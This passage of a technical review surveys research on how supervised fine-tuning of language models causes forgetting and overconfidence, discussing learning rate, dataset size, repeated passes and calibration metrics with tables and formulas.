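| Qwen 3 4B | Tülu 3 | 79.1% | 34.4% | 2,689 | About 5,100 |
| OLMo 3 7B | OpenAssistant | 77.9% | 37.3% | 5,347 | About 9,000 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Dolci | 77.9% | 30.7% | 4,638 | About 10,500 |

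The much larger Tülu 3 neither fixed the problem nor clearly made it worse. The model trained on it did slightly better on WildHalu and slightly worse on biographies. It made far fewer false claims about people, but only because it wrote less, with about 16 checkable claims per biography compared with 28. Writing less probably inflates its biography score and could also explain its small lead on WildHalu.

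The models also differ in more than the size of their datasets. Becker and colleagues trained on OpenAssistant for five epochs, about 545 steps, while the official OLMo model was trained with its own settings.

The OLMo pair shows the largest difference, 6.6 percentage points on biographies. Length doesn't explain it, because the two models wrote similar amounts. But when every biography counts equally and refusals count as fully supported, the scores are nearly the same, 34.7% for Dolci and 35.2% for OpenAssistant. This suggests that much of the gap comes from the Dolci model's longest biographies.

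## How much else is forgotten, and is the amount of data to blame?

Fine-tuning can weaken abilities other than factual recall, such as following instructions, writing code and refusing harmful requests. Larger datasets can make this loss worse, but the learning rate often matters much more. With the same training examples, one learning rate can leave these abilities almost intact while another severely damages them.

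### Counting lost answers one by one

An average score can hide forgetting, because questions the model newly gets right offset those it newly gets wrong. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a chat model, and its accuracy on a multiple-choice reasoning test fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%. Yet the fine-tuned model answered 32.8% of the questions differently from the original.

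Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compared models question by question. They call the share of questions that go from right to wrong "forgetting" and the share that go from wrong to right "backward transfer". The change in accuracy is backward transfer minus forgetting.

Lucky guesses complicate the count. If a model guesses correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards, it seems to have forgotten something it never knew. The team corrects for this with

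$$F_{\text{true}} = F - \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}})$$

where *F* is the raw share of questions that went from right to wrong, *a*_pre and *a*_post are the accuracies before and after training, and *k* is the number of options. (Negative results count as zero.) The fraction estimates how many of the original right answers were luck. With four options, a guessing model gets three questions wrong for each one it gets right, so 20% wrong answers imply about 6.7% lucky ones. The last factor is the share of questions that the model gets wrong after training.

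Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% and no question goes from wrong to right, so that *F* is 10%. The correction is (0.2 / 3) × 0.3 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points, which leaves 8%. The paper gives about 6%, which doesn't follow from its formula.

The correction is also probably too small. It uses the error rate over the whole test, but a model will mostly have to guess again on the questions it guessed at before, and a guess among four options is wrong 75% of the time. A model with 80% accuracy is guessing on 26.7% of the questions. If its knowledge doesn't change and it guesses afresh each time, 26.7% × 0.25 × 0.75 = 5% of all questions will go from right to wrong. The formula subtracts only 1.3 points and counts the other 3.7 as forgetting.

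Real models often repeat their guesses, so the error may be smaller. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that extra training seems to have left almost unchanged, had 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% backward transfer. Still, corrected figures of a few per cent could be mostly noise.

### What instruction tuning costs

Harmon and colleagues used this measure to compare base models with the versions that their developers had trained to follow instructions. The results for the Qwen 2.5 family were:

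| Category and measure | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All categories, forgetting | 8.5% | 8.2% | 8.0% | 6.7% |
| All categories, backward transfer | 10.5% | 11.0% | 8.9% | 8.2% |
| Mathematics, forgetting | 7.7% | 4.2% | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| Mathematics, backward transfer | 18.9% | 19.0% | 17.8% | 15.9% |
| Liberal arts, forgetting | 8.7% | 6.6% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Science and technology, forgetting | 6.5% | 5.4% | 4.5% | 4.4% |
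| "Knowledge", forgetting | 6.8% | 15.0% | 23.4% | 15.3% |

After fine-tuning, every model gained more correct answers than it lost, and the gains were largest in mathematics. Harmon and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the tuned models making better use of knowledge already stored in them.

They also conclude that larger models forget less, which is true of the overall figures but not of the Knowledge category, where forgetting more than tripled between the 3B and 14B models. Larger models had more correct answers to forget. Before tuning, the 3B model answered 47.3% of the questions in this category correctly and the 14B model answered 76.9%, after correcting for guesses. But as a share of each model's correct answers, forgetting still rose from 14% to 30%, and it was still 22% in the 32B model.

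Despite the category's name, the rise may have little to do with stored facts, because the category combines general-knowledge questions from the MMLU exam with an object-counting task and a reading-comprehension test. Forgetting declined with size in the liberal arts and science categories, which consist mostly of MMLU questions on subjects such as history, law and biology.

Some of the measured loss may also come from how the team prompted the models. They gave the base models a few solved examples but gave the tuned models only instructions. In a separate test on models trained further on computer code, forgetting looked much worse without solved examples, because the models embedded their answers in code.

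These comparisons don't show how forgetting depends on the amount of data. The team got closer to an answer by comparing low-data and high-data groups of models that other developers had fine-tuned on worked reasoning. Within each size class below, all the models started from the same instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 model.

| Fine-tuned model | Size | Amount of data | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
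| s1.1 | 7B | Low | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| OpenThinker3 | 7B | High | 8.4% | 9.7% |
| OpenThinker | 7B | High | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning | 7B | High | 17.7% | 6.7% |
| LIMO | 32B | Low | 2.6% | 6.2% |
| s1.1 | 32B | Low | 3.9% | 6.2% |
| OpenThinker2 | 32B | High | 2.9% | 5.3% |

At 7B, the three high-data models forgot more than the low-data one, though OpenThinker3 forgot only slightly more. At 32B, the high-data model fell between the two low-data ones. The Nemotron model did worst, and it also had the narrowest training data, which consisted of programming problems. Part of its loss came from formatting, because it often put its answers inside Python code. Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the high-data results, although a broad mix of subjects seemed to help.

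### Two formulas for forgetting

Controlled experiments show a clearer effect of dataset size. In January 2024, Kalajdzievski tried to predict forgetting from the length of training and the number of trained weights. Kalajdzievski used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 2 7B Chat for 260 steps, either on OpenOrca, a set of instructions with answers from OpenAI models, or on news articles too recent for the model to have seen.

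Forgetting here refers to how poorly the fine-tuned model predicts the tokens that the original model would have chosen on Wikipedia text, rather than to lost answers. As with KL divergence, any departure from the original model counts as forgetting, even an improvement.

Forgetting rose in almost a straight line as the loss on the fine-tuning data fell:

$$L_f = s - c\,L_{ft}$$

*L*_f is forgetting and *L*_ft is the fine-tuning loss. The fitted values were *s* = 2.05 and *c* = 1.73 for OpenOrca, and *s* = 3.13 and *c* = 1.06 for the news articles. So on OpenOrca, each 0.1 reduction in fine-tuning loss came with 0.17 more forgetting.

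The second formula predicts forgetting from *P*, the number of trained weights, and *N*, the number of steps. With its constants combined, it is

$$L_f = s' - c'\left[\left(\frac{a}{P}\right)^{\alpha} + \left(\frac{b}{N}\right)^{\beta}\right]^{\rho}$$

For OpenOrca, *s*′ is 0.986, *c*′ is 0.00347, *a* is 388,000, *b* is 23.6, α is 0.0351, β is 0.147 and ρ is 7.69. The exponents for the news articles are similar, with α at 0.0458, β at 0.104 and ρ at 7.60. For the smallest LoRA addition, which has about 20 million trained weights, the OpenOrca formula gives forgetting of 0.80 after 100 steps and 0.86 after 200. With 32 times as many trained weights, it gives 0.91 after 200 steps.

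Each step used new examples, so the number of examples and the number of steps rose together, and the formula can't separate their effects. Fine-tuning also made the model less safe. The original model refused 32 of 50 harmful requests, but it refused 24 after training on news and 16 after training on OpenOrca.

Kalajdzievski went too far in concluding that neither stopping early nor training fewer weights can avoid forgetting, on the grounds that a model that learns the new task equally well will forget just as much. The experiments varied the number of steps and weights but not the learning rate. The straight line relating loss to forgetting also fitted poorly when applied to other ways of fine-tuning, such as training only the top three layers, with an R² of 0.19. Models could evidently reach a similar loss with different amounts of forgetting.

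Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured forgetting as the rise in loss on the kind of text used in pretraining. They trained models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, with between 300,000 and 30 million tokens of each. This was ordinary next-token training on documents rather than on questions and answers. In some runs they mixed in a small share of pretraining text. Across 1,500 runs, the formula that fitted best was

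$$L_{pt} = L_{pt}^{0} + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,M\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

Here *L*_pt and *L*⁰_pt are the losses on pretraining text after and before fine-tuning, *D* is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, *M* is the number of parameters in the model, and *p* is the share of pretraining text in the mix. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each kind of text:

| Fine-tuning text | *A* | *B* | α | β | *E* |
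|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers (arXiv) | 1,523 | 544 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Mathematics problems | 389 | 9,135 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Computer code (GitHub) | 85 | 1,512 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Wikipedia | 239 | 287 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The exponent β determines how much the amount of data matters. Doubling the dataset multiplies the middle term of the formula by 2^β. This factor is 1.36 for mathematics problems but only 1.07 for Wikipedia, which is closer to the pretraining text.

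For scientific papers, the formula gives these increases in loss:

| Fine-tuning tokens | 41M model | 41M model, 1% pretraining text | 1.27B model | 1.27B model, 1% pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 3 million | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 30 million | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

More data increases forgetting, especially in the small model. But in the larger model, a hundredfold increase in data raises the predicted damage only from 0.07 to 0.11, and more than half of that 0.11 is the constant *E*. Bethune and colleagues attribute *E* to the learning rate, which was higher than at the end of pretraining. Continuing to train on pretraining text at that rate would have raised the loss too.

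The team's rule of thumb is that 1% of pretraining text is enough to prevent forgetting. For the largest model, that is nearly right, since little more than *E* remains. For the smallest model with 30 million tokens, 1% removes about two-thirds of the predicted increase. (How well such mixing works as a remedy in SFT is a separate question.)

More fine-tuning data seems to increase forgetting mainly by making training longer. Bethune and colleagues stopped each run when its loss on unseen fine-tuning text was lowest. Larger datasets took more steps to reach that point, and the researchers argue that the model drifted further from its original state as a result. It is uncertain whether the formula would hold for larger models or with a fixed number of steps.

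### The same data at a lower learning rate

A more direct test changes the learning rate and keeps the data the same. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct to choose software tools and fill in the details each tool needs. Both runs below made two passes over the same 4,046 examples. The scores are percentages, averaged over three repeats.

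| Test | Before fine-tuning | Learning rate 0.00005, batch size 64 | Learning rate 0.00001, batch size 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use (the new task) | 41.24 | 67.35 | 66.32 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 73.26 | 40.05 | 69.86 |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 64.02 | 47.36 | 61.18 |
| Avoiding misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 47.86 | 36.11 | 45.74 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 71.76 | 70.48 | 71.57 |
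| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 61.99 | 58.27 | 61.10 |
| Resolving pronouns (WinoGrande) | 70.96 | 73.32 | 71.77 |
| Average of the six earlier abilities | 64.97 | 54.26 | 63.54 |

The run with gentler settings scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task but retained 9.27 points more of the earlier abilities (before rounding). The new task had only 97 test questions, so the 1.03-point gap is one question. A developer who chose settings by tool-use score alone would have picked the harsher run.

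Both runs used the same amount of data, so dataset size can't explain the difference between them. The number of steps can't explain it either, because the gentler run took about 506 steps and forgot far less than the harsher one, which took about 126.

The two runs differ in both learning rate and batch size, but a wider set of runs points to the learning rate as the main cause. At low learning rates, smaller batches generally helped the model learn the new task without making it forget more, and a third pass over the data had little effect on forgetting. At high rates, the damage appeared early in training, so fewer passes would not have prevented it.

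It is still unclear why a high learning rate does so much harm. Joshi and colleagues found no noticeable difference in how far the weights had moved between runs with severe forgetting and those without, so larger weight changes don't seem to explain it. The forgetting didn't show up in the loss on the new task either, so a developer has to test the earlier abilities directly.

### A joint score for learning and forgetting

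To choose settings with both goals in mind, Joshi and colleagues add the gain on the new task to the change in the average score on earlier abilities:

$$U = \Delta_L + \Delta_R$$

In the tool-use example, the harsher run gained 26.11 points on the new task and lost 10.71 on earlier abilities, for a joint score of 15.40. The gentler run gained 25.08 and lost 1.43, for a joint score of 23.65. In another experiment, on chemistry questions, choosing the SFT settings by new-task score alone rather than by joint score gained 2.2 more points on the new task but lost 7.1 more points on earlier abilities.

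The joint score counts a point on the new task the same as a point on the average of all the earlier ones, so it can hide a large loss in one earlier ability. With nine earlier abilities in the average, an 18-point fall in one of them lowers the joint score by only 2 points. When the team trained the model on bar-exam questions, the SFT settings with the best joint score lowered its accuracy on mathematics problems by about 19 points.

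Joshi and colleagues consider a second rule, which is to limit forgetting and pick the settings that let the model learn the most within that limit. This is easier to apply when a developer knows how much forgetting is acceptable for an application. A separate limit for each important ability would protect those abilities better than a limit on the average, but it would need more testing.

### Does it matter who wrote the training text?

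The learning-rate results are relevant to a dispute about why SFT causes forgetting. SFT trains a model on text that people or other models wrote, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own answers. According to Joshi and colleagues, Idan Shenfeld's team and Howard Chen's team attribute forgetting to this difference in recent papers. They argue that when a model trains on its own output, the training text changes along with the model, which helps the model keep its existing abilities.

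If text from elsewhere were the main cause, changing the learning rate should not remove most of the forgetting. To test this, Joshi and colleagues returned to the experiments that Chen's team had used and compared SFT at two settings with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Each cell gives the gain on the new task, then the change in the average of five earlier abilities, in percentage points.

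| Model and new task | SFT, higher learning rate | SFT, lower learning rate | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +9.34 / −33.00 | +12.13 / +0.55 | +11.95 / −1.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | +22.56 / −25.92 | +18.16 / −1.60 | +21.39 / −1.97 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | +4.32 / −24.00 | +6.23 / −2.72 | +8.65 / −0.09 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, following instructions | +26.25 / −20.77 | +24.61 / −3.88 | +21.60 / −0.26 |

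A model can avoid severe forgetting without training on its own output. The clearest example is in the first row, where SFT on the same outside text went from a loss of 33 points to no loss, and the model learned the new task better.

GRPO may still help, because in the smaller model it preserved earlier abilities better than either version of SFT. The setup also gave SFT a slight advantage, since the team looked for better SFT settings but used only one GRPO setting per experiment.

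A fairer test gave both sides a range of settings. Shenfeld's team had proposed self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), a method that learns from example answers but trains on the model's own text. The model writes an answer to a question. A second copy of the model, which also sees the example answer, gives its own probabilities for the next token at each point in the first copy's answer. Training moves the first copy towards those probabilities. SDFT differs from the self-distillation in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, which penalises a model for departing from an earlier copy of itself.

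Joshi and colleagues tuned SFT and SDFT for the best joint score on three tasks, this time averaging nine earlier abilities:

| New task | Method | Gain on new task | Loss of earlier abilities | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | SFT | 34.6 | 1.4 | 33.2 |
| Chemistry | SDFT | 37.0 | 3.2 | 33.8 |
| Tool use | SFT | 28.5 | 2.8 | 25.8 |
| Tool use | SDFT | 28.5 | 2.1 | 26.4 |
| Bar exam | SFT | 23.3 | 9.9 | 13.4 |
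| Bar exam | SDFT | 26.7 | 5.4 | 21.3 |

SDFT and SFT perform about equally well on chemistry and tool use, but SDFT is clearly better on the bar exam. If the acceptable loss is at most 3 points, SDFT gains 18.5 points on the exam and SFT gains 7.3. SDFT also tolerated a wider range of learning rates, but it still caused severe forgetting when the rate was high enough. It took roughly 1.9 times as much computation to train as SFT.

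Shenfeld's and Chen's teams seem to be right that training a model on its own text can protect its abilities, but the large gaps between methods in some comparisons are due in large part to the learning rate chosen for SFT. It is still unclear why the bar exam was so much harder for SFT than the other two tasks.

### Lost knowledge or broken answers?

Most of the losses were on tests that required the model to write an answer. These tests covered following instructions, writing code, solving mathematics problems and responding safely to harmful requests. At the highest learning rate, scores on them fell by about 20–49 points across the three new tasks and both methods. Scores on tests with a fixed set of answers, such as MMLU, fell by only 3–8 points.

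This suggests that the models kept much of the knowledge those tests measure but became worse at producing usable answers. A small change in how a model writes can break a program or violate a formatting instruction, even when the right option on a multiple-choice test remains the most probable. Joshi and colleagues propose testing the same abilities with both multiple-choice and generated answers to separate lost knowledge from difficulty in using it.

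But a steady MMLU score doesn't rule out factual forgetting. Recognising the right answer among four options is easier than recalling it, and none of these experiments set out to teach the model unfamiliar facts. When Gekhman and colleagues taught a model such facts, the damage to known facts persisted whether they raised or lowered the learning rate tenfold. A lower learning rate may protect a model's skills without preventing this damage.

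### Fresh examples and repeated passes

A developer can train for longer by adding examples or by making more passes over the same ones. Extra passes can make a model worse at following general instructions. O'Neill and colleagues fully fine-tuned Qwen 3 8B on 5,000 examples from a customer-support task and tested its general instruction-following on IFEval. The untuned model scored about 0.78, and the fine-tuned model scored 0.73 after two passes and 0.34 after eight. This was one of the steepest declines, and the IFEval score barely changed after fine-tuning on some other tasks.

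The pattern also appeared with larger datasets of 10,000 or 15,000 examples. In ten of 12 comparisons, instruction-following was worse after four passes over the data than after one, by an average of 0.15. LoRA didn't prevent the decline.

Repetition may not be the whole cause, since every extra pass also adds training steps. O'Neill and colleagues normally lowered the learning rate gradually during training, but they trained one model for eight passes without doing so. It reached nearly the same loss on unseen data as the normal run, but its instruction-following score was 0.15 instead of 0.39. Part of the damage seems to come from keeping the learning rate high for a long time. This was a single comparison, but it fits with what Joshi and colleagues found at low learning rates.

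How much a model forgets can also depend on the optimizer, the algorithm that uses the loss to update the weights. Models trained with Muon scored an average of 0.09 higher on instruction-following than those trained with AdamW, the usual optimizer, and did about equally well on the tasks they were trained for.

Fresh examples lowered the loss more than repeated ones did. In separate runs that used each example only once, with models of three sizes, raising the number of examples from 5,000 to 15,000 lowered the loss by about 20% on one task and 8% on another.

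O'Neill and colleagues infer that more examples and fewer passes would also have preserved instruction-following. That is plausible, but the comparisons between fresh and repeated examples measured only loss on the trained task, not other abilities. Fresh examples can also cause forgetting, since all of the forgetting that Kalajdzievski measured arose within a single pass.

Kopiczko and colleagues' results on long reasoning seem to support the opposite conclusion, because repetition improved their models' benchmark accuracy even as the loss on unseen solutions rose.

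Loss and accuracy can diverge like this because there are many ways to write a correct solution. Suppose the next word in the reference solution is "therefore", and the model's probability for it falls from 0.2 to 0.02 because the model now gives much more probability to "so". The loss on that word rises from 1.6 to 3.9, but the solution is no worse, and a benchmark that checks only the final answer would not detect the change. Repetition can make a model concentrate its probability on one way of writing, which raises the loss, while also helping it reach an answer more reliably.

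The benefit of repetition also depends on the kind of task. In Kopiczko and colleagues' runs, repetition apparently taught models to finish long solutions, which they can learn from a small set of examples. Models already did well on the customer tasks after one or two passes, so further repetition had less to improve.

Kopiczko and colleagues' models scored higher in mathematics and science after 32 passes, but those scores don't measure what the repetition did to the models' other abilities. In the customer-support runs, the score on the trained task held up through eight passes while general instruction-following collapsed. Anyone who uses repetition to teach reasoning would need to test for such losses separately.

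## Does fine-tuning make a model's confidence less reliable?

Fine-tuning often makes a model overconfident, particularly when training continues after accuracy has stopped improving. But much of the overconfidence in finished chat models comes from later training stages, and there is little evidence that a larger SFT dataset makes it worse. The examples that make a model overconfident also tend to be the least harmful to its factual accuracy, because they contain facts it already knows.

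### Measuring confidence

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 90% confidence and gets 70 right. Its confidence is 20 points higher than its accuracy, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.20. Since a model's confidence normally varies between answers, researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, usually ten, and average the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

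Here *N* is the total number of answers, |*B*ₘ| is the number in group *m*, and acc and conf are the group's accuracy and average confidence. If the same model answers another 100 questions with 60% confidence and gets 60 right, that group has no gap, and the overall ECE falls to 0.10.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero. Some researchers therefore also report AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 if confidence is unrelated to correctness and 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

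Researchers measure a model's confidence in three main ways. They can use the probabilities of the answer's tokens, usually averaging them if there is more than one. Predictable words inflate that average. If a model writes "in France" with a probability of 0.9 for "in" and 0.5 for "France", the average is 0.7. Researchers can also ask the same question several times and measure how well the answers agree, although a model that repeats the same mistake will look confident. Or they can ask the model to state its confidence, for example as a percentage.

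### Is SFT to blame, or later training?

Chat models are clearly less well calibrated than the base models they come from. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six pairs on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. They tested each chat model twice, once with the base model's plain prompt and once in the usual chat format. They calculated expected calibration error (ECE) from the probabilities of all four options, not just the chosen one.

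| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

The average ECE rises from 0.06 in the base models to 0.19 in the tuned models with the plain prompt and 0.22 in the chat format, so the format explains only a small part of the change. Calibration worsened even though accuracy improved. The tuned models were also worse calibrated when asked to give their confidence as a percentage, with an average ECE of 0.61 in the chat format against 0.39 for the base models.

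These comparisons can't isolate the effect of SFT, because developers usually follow it with further training on preferences or rewards. The developers of the Olmo 2 models released a copy after each stage, so the effect of each stage can be measured separately. The first stage is SFT, the second is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and the last is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the ECE of the 7B copies on TriviaQA.

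| Source of the confidence | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.163 | 0.196 | 0.212 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.258 | 0.197 | 0.191 |
| The model's own statement | 0.300 | 0.227 | 0.205 |

Token probabilities became less reliable at each later stage, while agreement and stated confidence became more reliable. Whether training harms calibration therefore depends on which measure of confidence is used.

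Tan and colleagues also found that the base model was better calibrated than the SFT copy, though they show this only in a chart. A method they developed roughly indicates how large the difference is. It maps the tuned model's final hidden state back to the one the base model would have had, then computes token probabilities from that state. For the SFT copy, this reduced ECE from 0.163 to 0.058, which suggests that SFT added a substantial part of the error.

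A count of confident errors also suggests that later training makes confidence less reliable than SFT does. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tracks the Tülu 3 models across training stages, limiting answers to about three tokens so that filler words don't distort the comparison. Confident errors rose from 63 to 258 after SFT, or from 0.28% to 1.16% of answers. Later stages increased them by up to 13.7 times.

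Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) provide the best evidence on supervised fine-tuning alone in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*. They fine-tuned Llama, Mistral and Gemma base models, with no later training stage, and found that calibration on MMLU got worse.

Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model's confidence less reliable. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that SFT gave Qwen 3 4B well-calibrated confidence, whereas reinforcement learning and DPO on the same data damaged it. However, the model had already been instruction-tuned, and the training data covered tasks that were also in the test. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) reports that instruction tuning worsened many measures of calibration on multiple-choice questions but may have improved some on open-ended ones.

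For models that reason before answering, it also matters when confidence is measured. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) suggests that SFT makes a model's completed reasoning look much like its teacher's whether or not the answer is right, so confidence in the finished reasoning does little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Confidence that outruns accuracy

Nothing in the SFT loss favours overconfidence on fresh, representative questions. Suppose a model chooses the right answer to 70% of yes-or-no questions of some kind. If it gives its chosen answer a probability *p*, its average loss is

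$$-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$$

If a model gets 70% of its training questions right and assigns each answer a confidence of *p*, its average cross-entropy loss is lowest at *p* = 0.7, where it equals 0.61. At *p* = 0.9 the loss is 0.76, so excess confidence is penalised. This penalty disappears if the model already gets every training question right, because the loss then keeps falling as *p* approaches 1.

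Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, showed how fine-tuning can make a model's confidence less reliable when the training data match what the model already knows. They used OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and sorted its training questions into known and unknown following the SliCK method. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on six equal-sized mixtures of these questions, ranging from entirely unknown to entirely known.

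When the model was trained on known questions, its test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps but its confidence kept climbing, whereas training on unknown questions raised accuracy and confidence together. By step 600, the model trained on known questions had an average confidence above 85% on both its right and wrong answers. Its AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.85 for the model trained on unknown questions.

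Calibration worsened even when known questions made up only a fifth of the training set. The team found the same pattern in Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and with full fine-tuning as well as LoRA. They also found it on multiple-choice medical questions that they had rewritten as open-ended ones.

Wang and colleagues suggest that known examples are so close to the model's existing predictions that it quickly becomes overconfident on them. The way they selected the questions may also contribute. If a training set contains only questions the model answers correctly, near-certainty is justified for that set, but it becomes overconfidence when the test includes questions the model can't answer. Training on unknown questions penalizes misplaced confidence, because the model gets them wrong at first and its loss is high wherever it was confident.

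Removing known examples didn't reliably solve the problem. Deleting a quarter of them improved calibration on ARC-Challenge, another set of science questions, but worsened it on OpenBookQA. Deletion also shrinks the training set, whereas the six mixtures were all the same size, so the results of the two experiments need not match.

### Unknown facts can hurt accuracy and help calibration

Wang and colleagues' results seem to contradict those of Gekhman and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts made a model answer fewer questions correctly. A developer who removes unfamiliar facts to prevent this increases the share of familiar examples, which Wang and colleagues found to cause overconfidence.

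Both measurements can be correct, because a model's accuracy can fall while its calibration improves. In a hypothetical example, a model is right 80% of the time with an average confidence of 95%. After training on facts it didn't know, it is right 60% of the time with an average confidence of 62%. Its error rate doubles, but the gap between its confidence and its accuracy shrinks from 15 points to 2.

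A model can learn to guess more freely while its probabilities become better calibrated. On unfamiliar MMLU questions, one of Kang and colleagues' models gave each of the four answer letters a probability approaching 25%, which is the right confidence for a pure guess. But the model still has to output one letter, and someone who sees only that letter can't tell it was a guess.

The experiments also taught the models different things. Gekhman and colleagues used obscure facts about particular people and places, and learning one of them doesn't help with a question about another. In Wang and colleagues' runs, accuracy on test questions rose as the model learned the unknown training questions, so it must have learned something that applied to both, such as how to handle that kind of question. "Unknown" may also have meant something different for multiple-choice questions. A model that guesses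 randomly among four options will be right about a quarter of the time, so if it never gets a question right, it probably consistently favors a wrong option.

Wang and colleagues also started with models that had already been instruction-tuned and may have been overconfident from the start, whereas Gekhman and colleagues started with a base model. Most of the damage to accuracy in the PaLM experiment came in later epochs, and Wang and colleagues' results don't show whether the benefit to calibration lasts that long. Because the two teams measured different outcomes in different models, the size of the trade-off in a single training run remains uncertain.

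### Does the number of examples matter?

Most evidence on "more" fine-tuning is about longer training. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that calibration worsened with more instruction-tuning steps in almost every group of experiments. LoRA harmed calibration less than full fine-tuning did.

The same study compared instruction datasets, and Alpaca did the most harm, possibly because it contains many examples with similar content and format. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern with Llama 3 8B, which had an ECE on MMLU of 0.113 after training on Alpaca, 0.050 after Tülu 3 and 0.038 after OpenHermes. Alpaca is by far the smallest of the three, so the largest datasets didn't produce the worst calibration. But the datasets also differ in variety and quality, either of which could explain the result.

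*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) varied the number of examples directly, fine-tuning six models on translation, reading comprehension and mathematics with 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 examples. It tested 12 ways of scoring confidence. When the number of epochs was fixed, the number of examples made a statistically significant difference in 31 of the 216 combinations of model, task and score.

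More examples also meant more steps, so the team repeated the comparison with 2,500 steps in every run. Significant differences then remained in only 13 combinations, which suggests that much of the apparent effect of dataset size came from longer training. However, fixing the number of steps meant that the smaller sets were repeated far more often. At the study's usual batch size of 8, 2,500 steps amount to 200 passes over 100 examples but only 10 passes over 2,000. The study doesn't report that more examples consistently improve or worsen calibration.

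Its measure also differs from ECE. The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) tests whether the least confident outputs are the worst ones:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{conf}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

Each AUC summarises how the average quality of the remaining outputs changes as outputs are removed in order of confidence, at random, or from worst to best by actual quality. A PRR of 1 means the ranking is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than chance. A model that overstates its confidence by 20 points on every answer could still have a PRR of 1.

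In the study's main result, fine-tuning made PRR worse in 112 combinations (43 of them statistically significant) and better in 104 (47 statistically significant). The authors conclude that calibration shifts substantially and unpredictably, which would be strong evidence against the idea that SFT always harms it.

But the near-even split is partly a product of how they counted. Some of the 12 scores rise when a model becomes more confident and others fall, and the team didn't reverse the second group. For BART, a small model from 2019, the PRR of token probability on reading comprehension rose by 0.626, while the PRR of token entropy, which measures uncertainty about the next token, fell by 0.638. Both changes reflect the same improvement, but the team counted the first as better and the second as worse. With the scores divided this way, the split would be fairly even almost regardless of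 what fine-tuning did.

With average token probability as the confidence measure, PRR improved in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task. This count is only a rough guide, because another table in the paper lists different values for the same comparisons, some with the opposite sign.

The study's answer-by-answer results fit better with other work. After the first epoch, token probabilities often rose whether or not the answers improved. For Llama 3.1 8B on reading comprehension, confidence rose while quality fell in 51% of cases, and confidence fell while quality rose in 12%. The study also reports that the models tended to become underconfident when confidence was measured by agreement between samples. That finding is less certain because the score used rises when samples disagree. If the team didn't reverse the score here either, the apparent underconfidence would actually be rising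 confidence.

*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) gives no clearer answer on how the amount of training data affects calibration. It trained a classifier, which picks a label instead of writing text. Expected calibration error (ECE) was highest with 10% of the training data, at 0.096, and lowest with 20%, at 0.041, but differences between data sizes were about as large as those between repeated runs.

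### Training a model to be less certain

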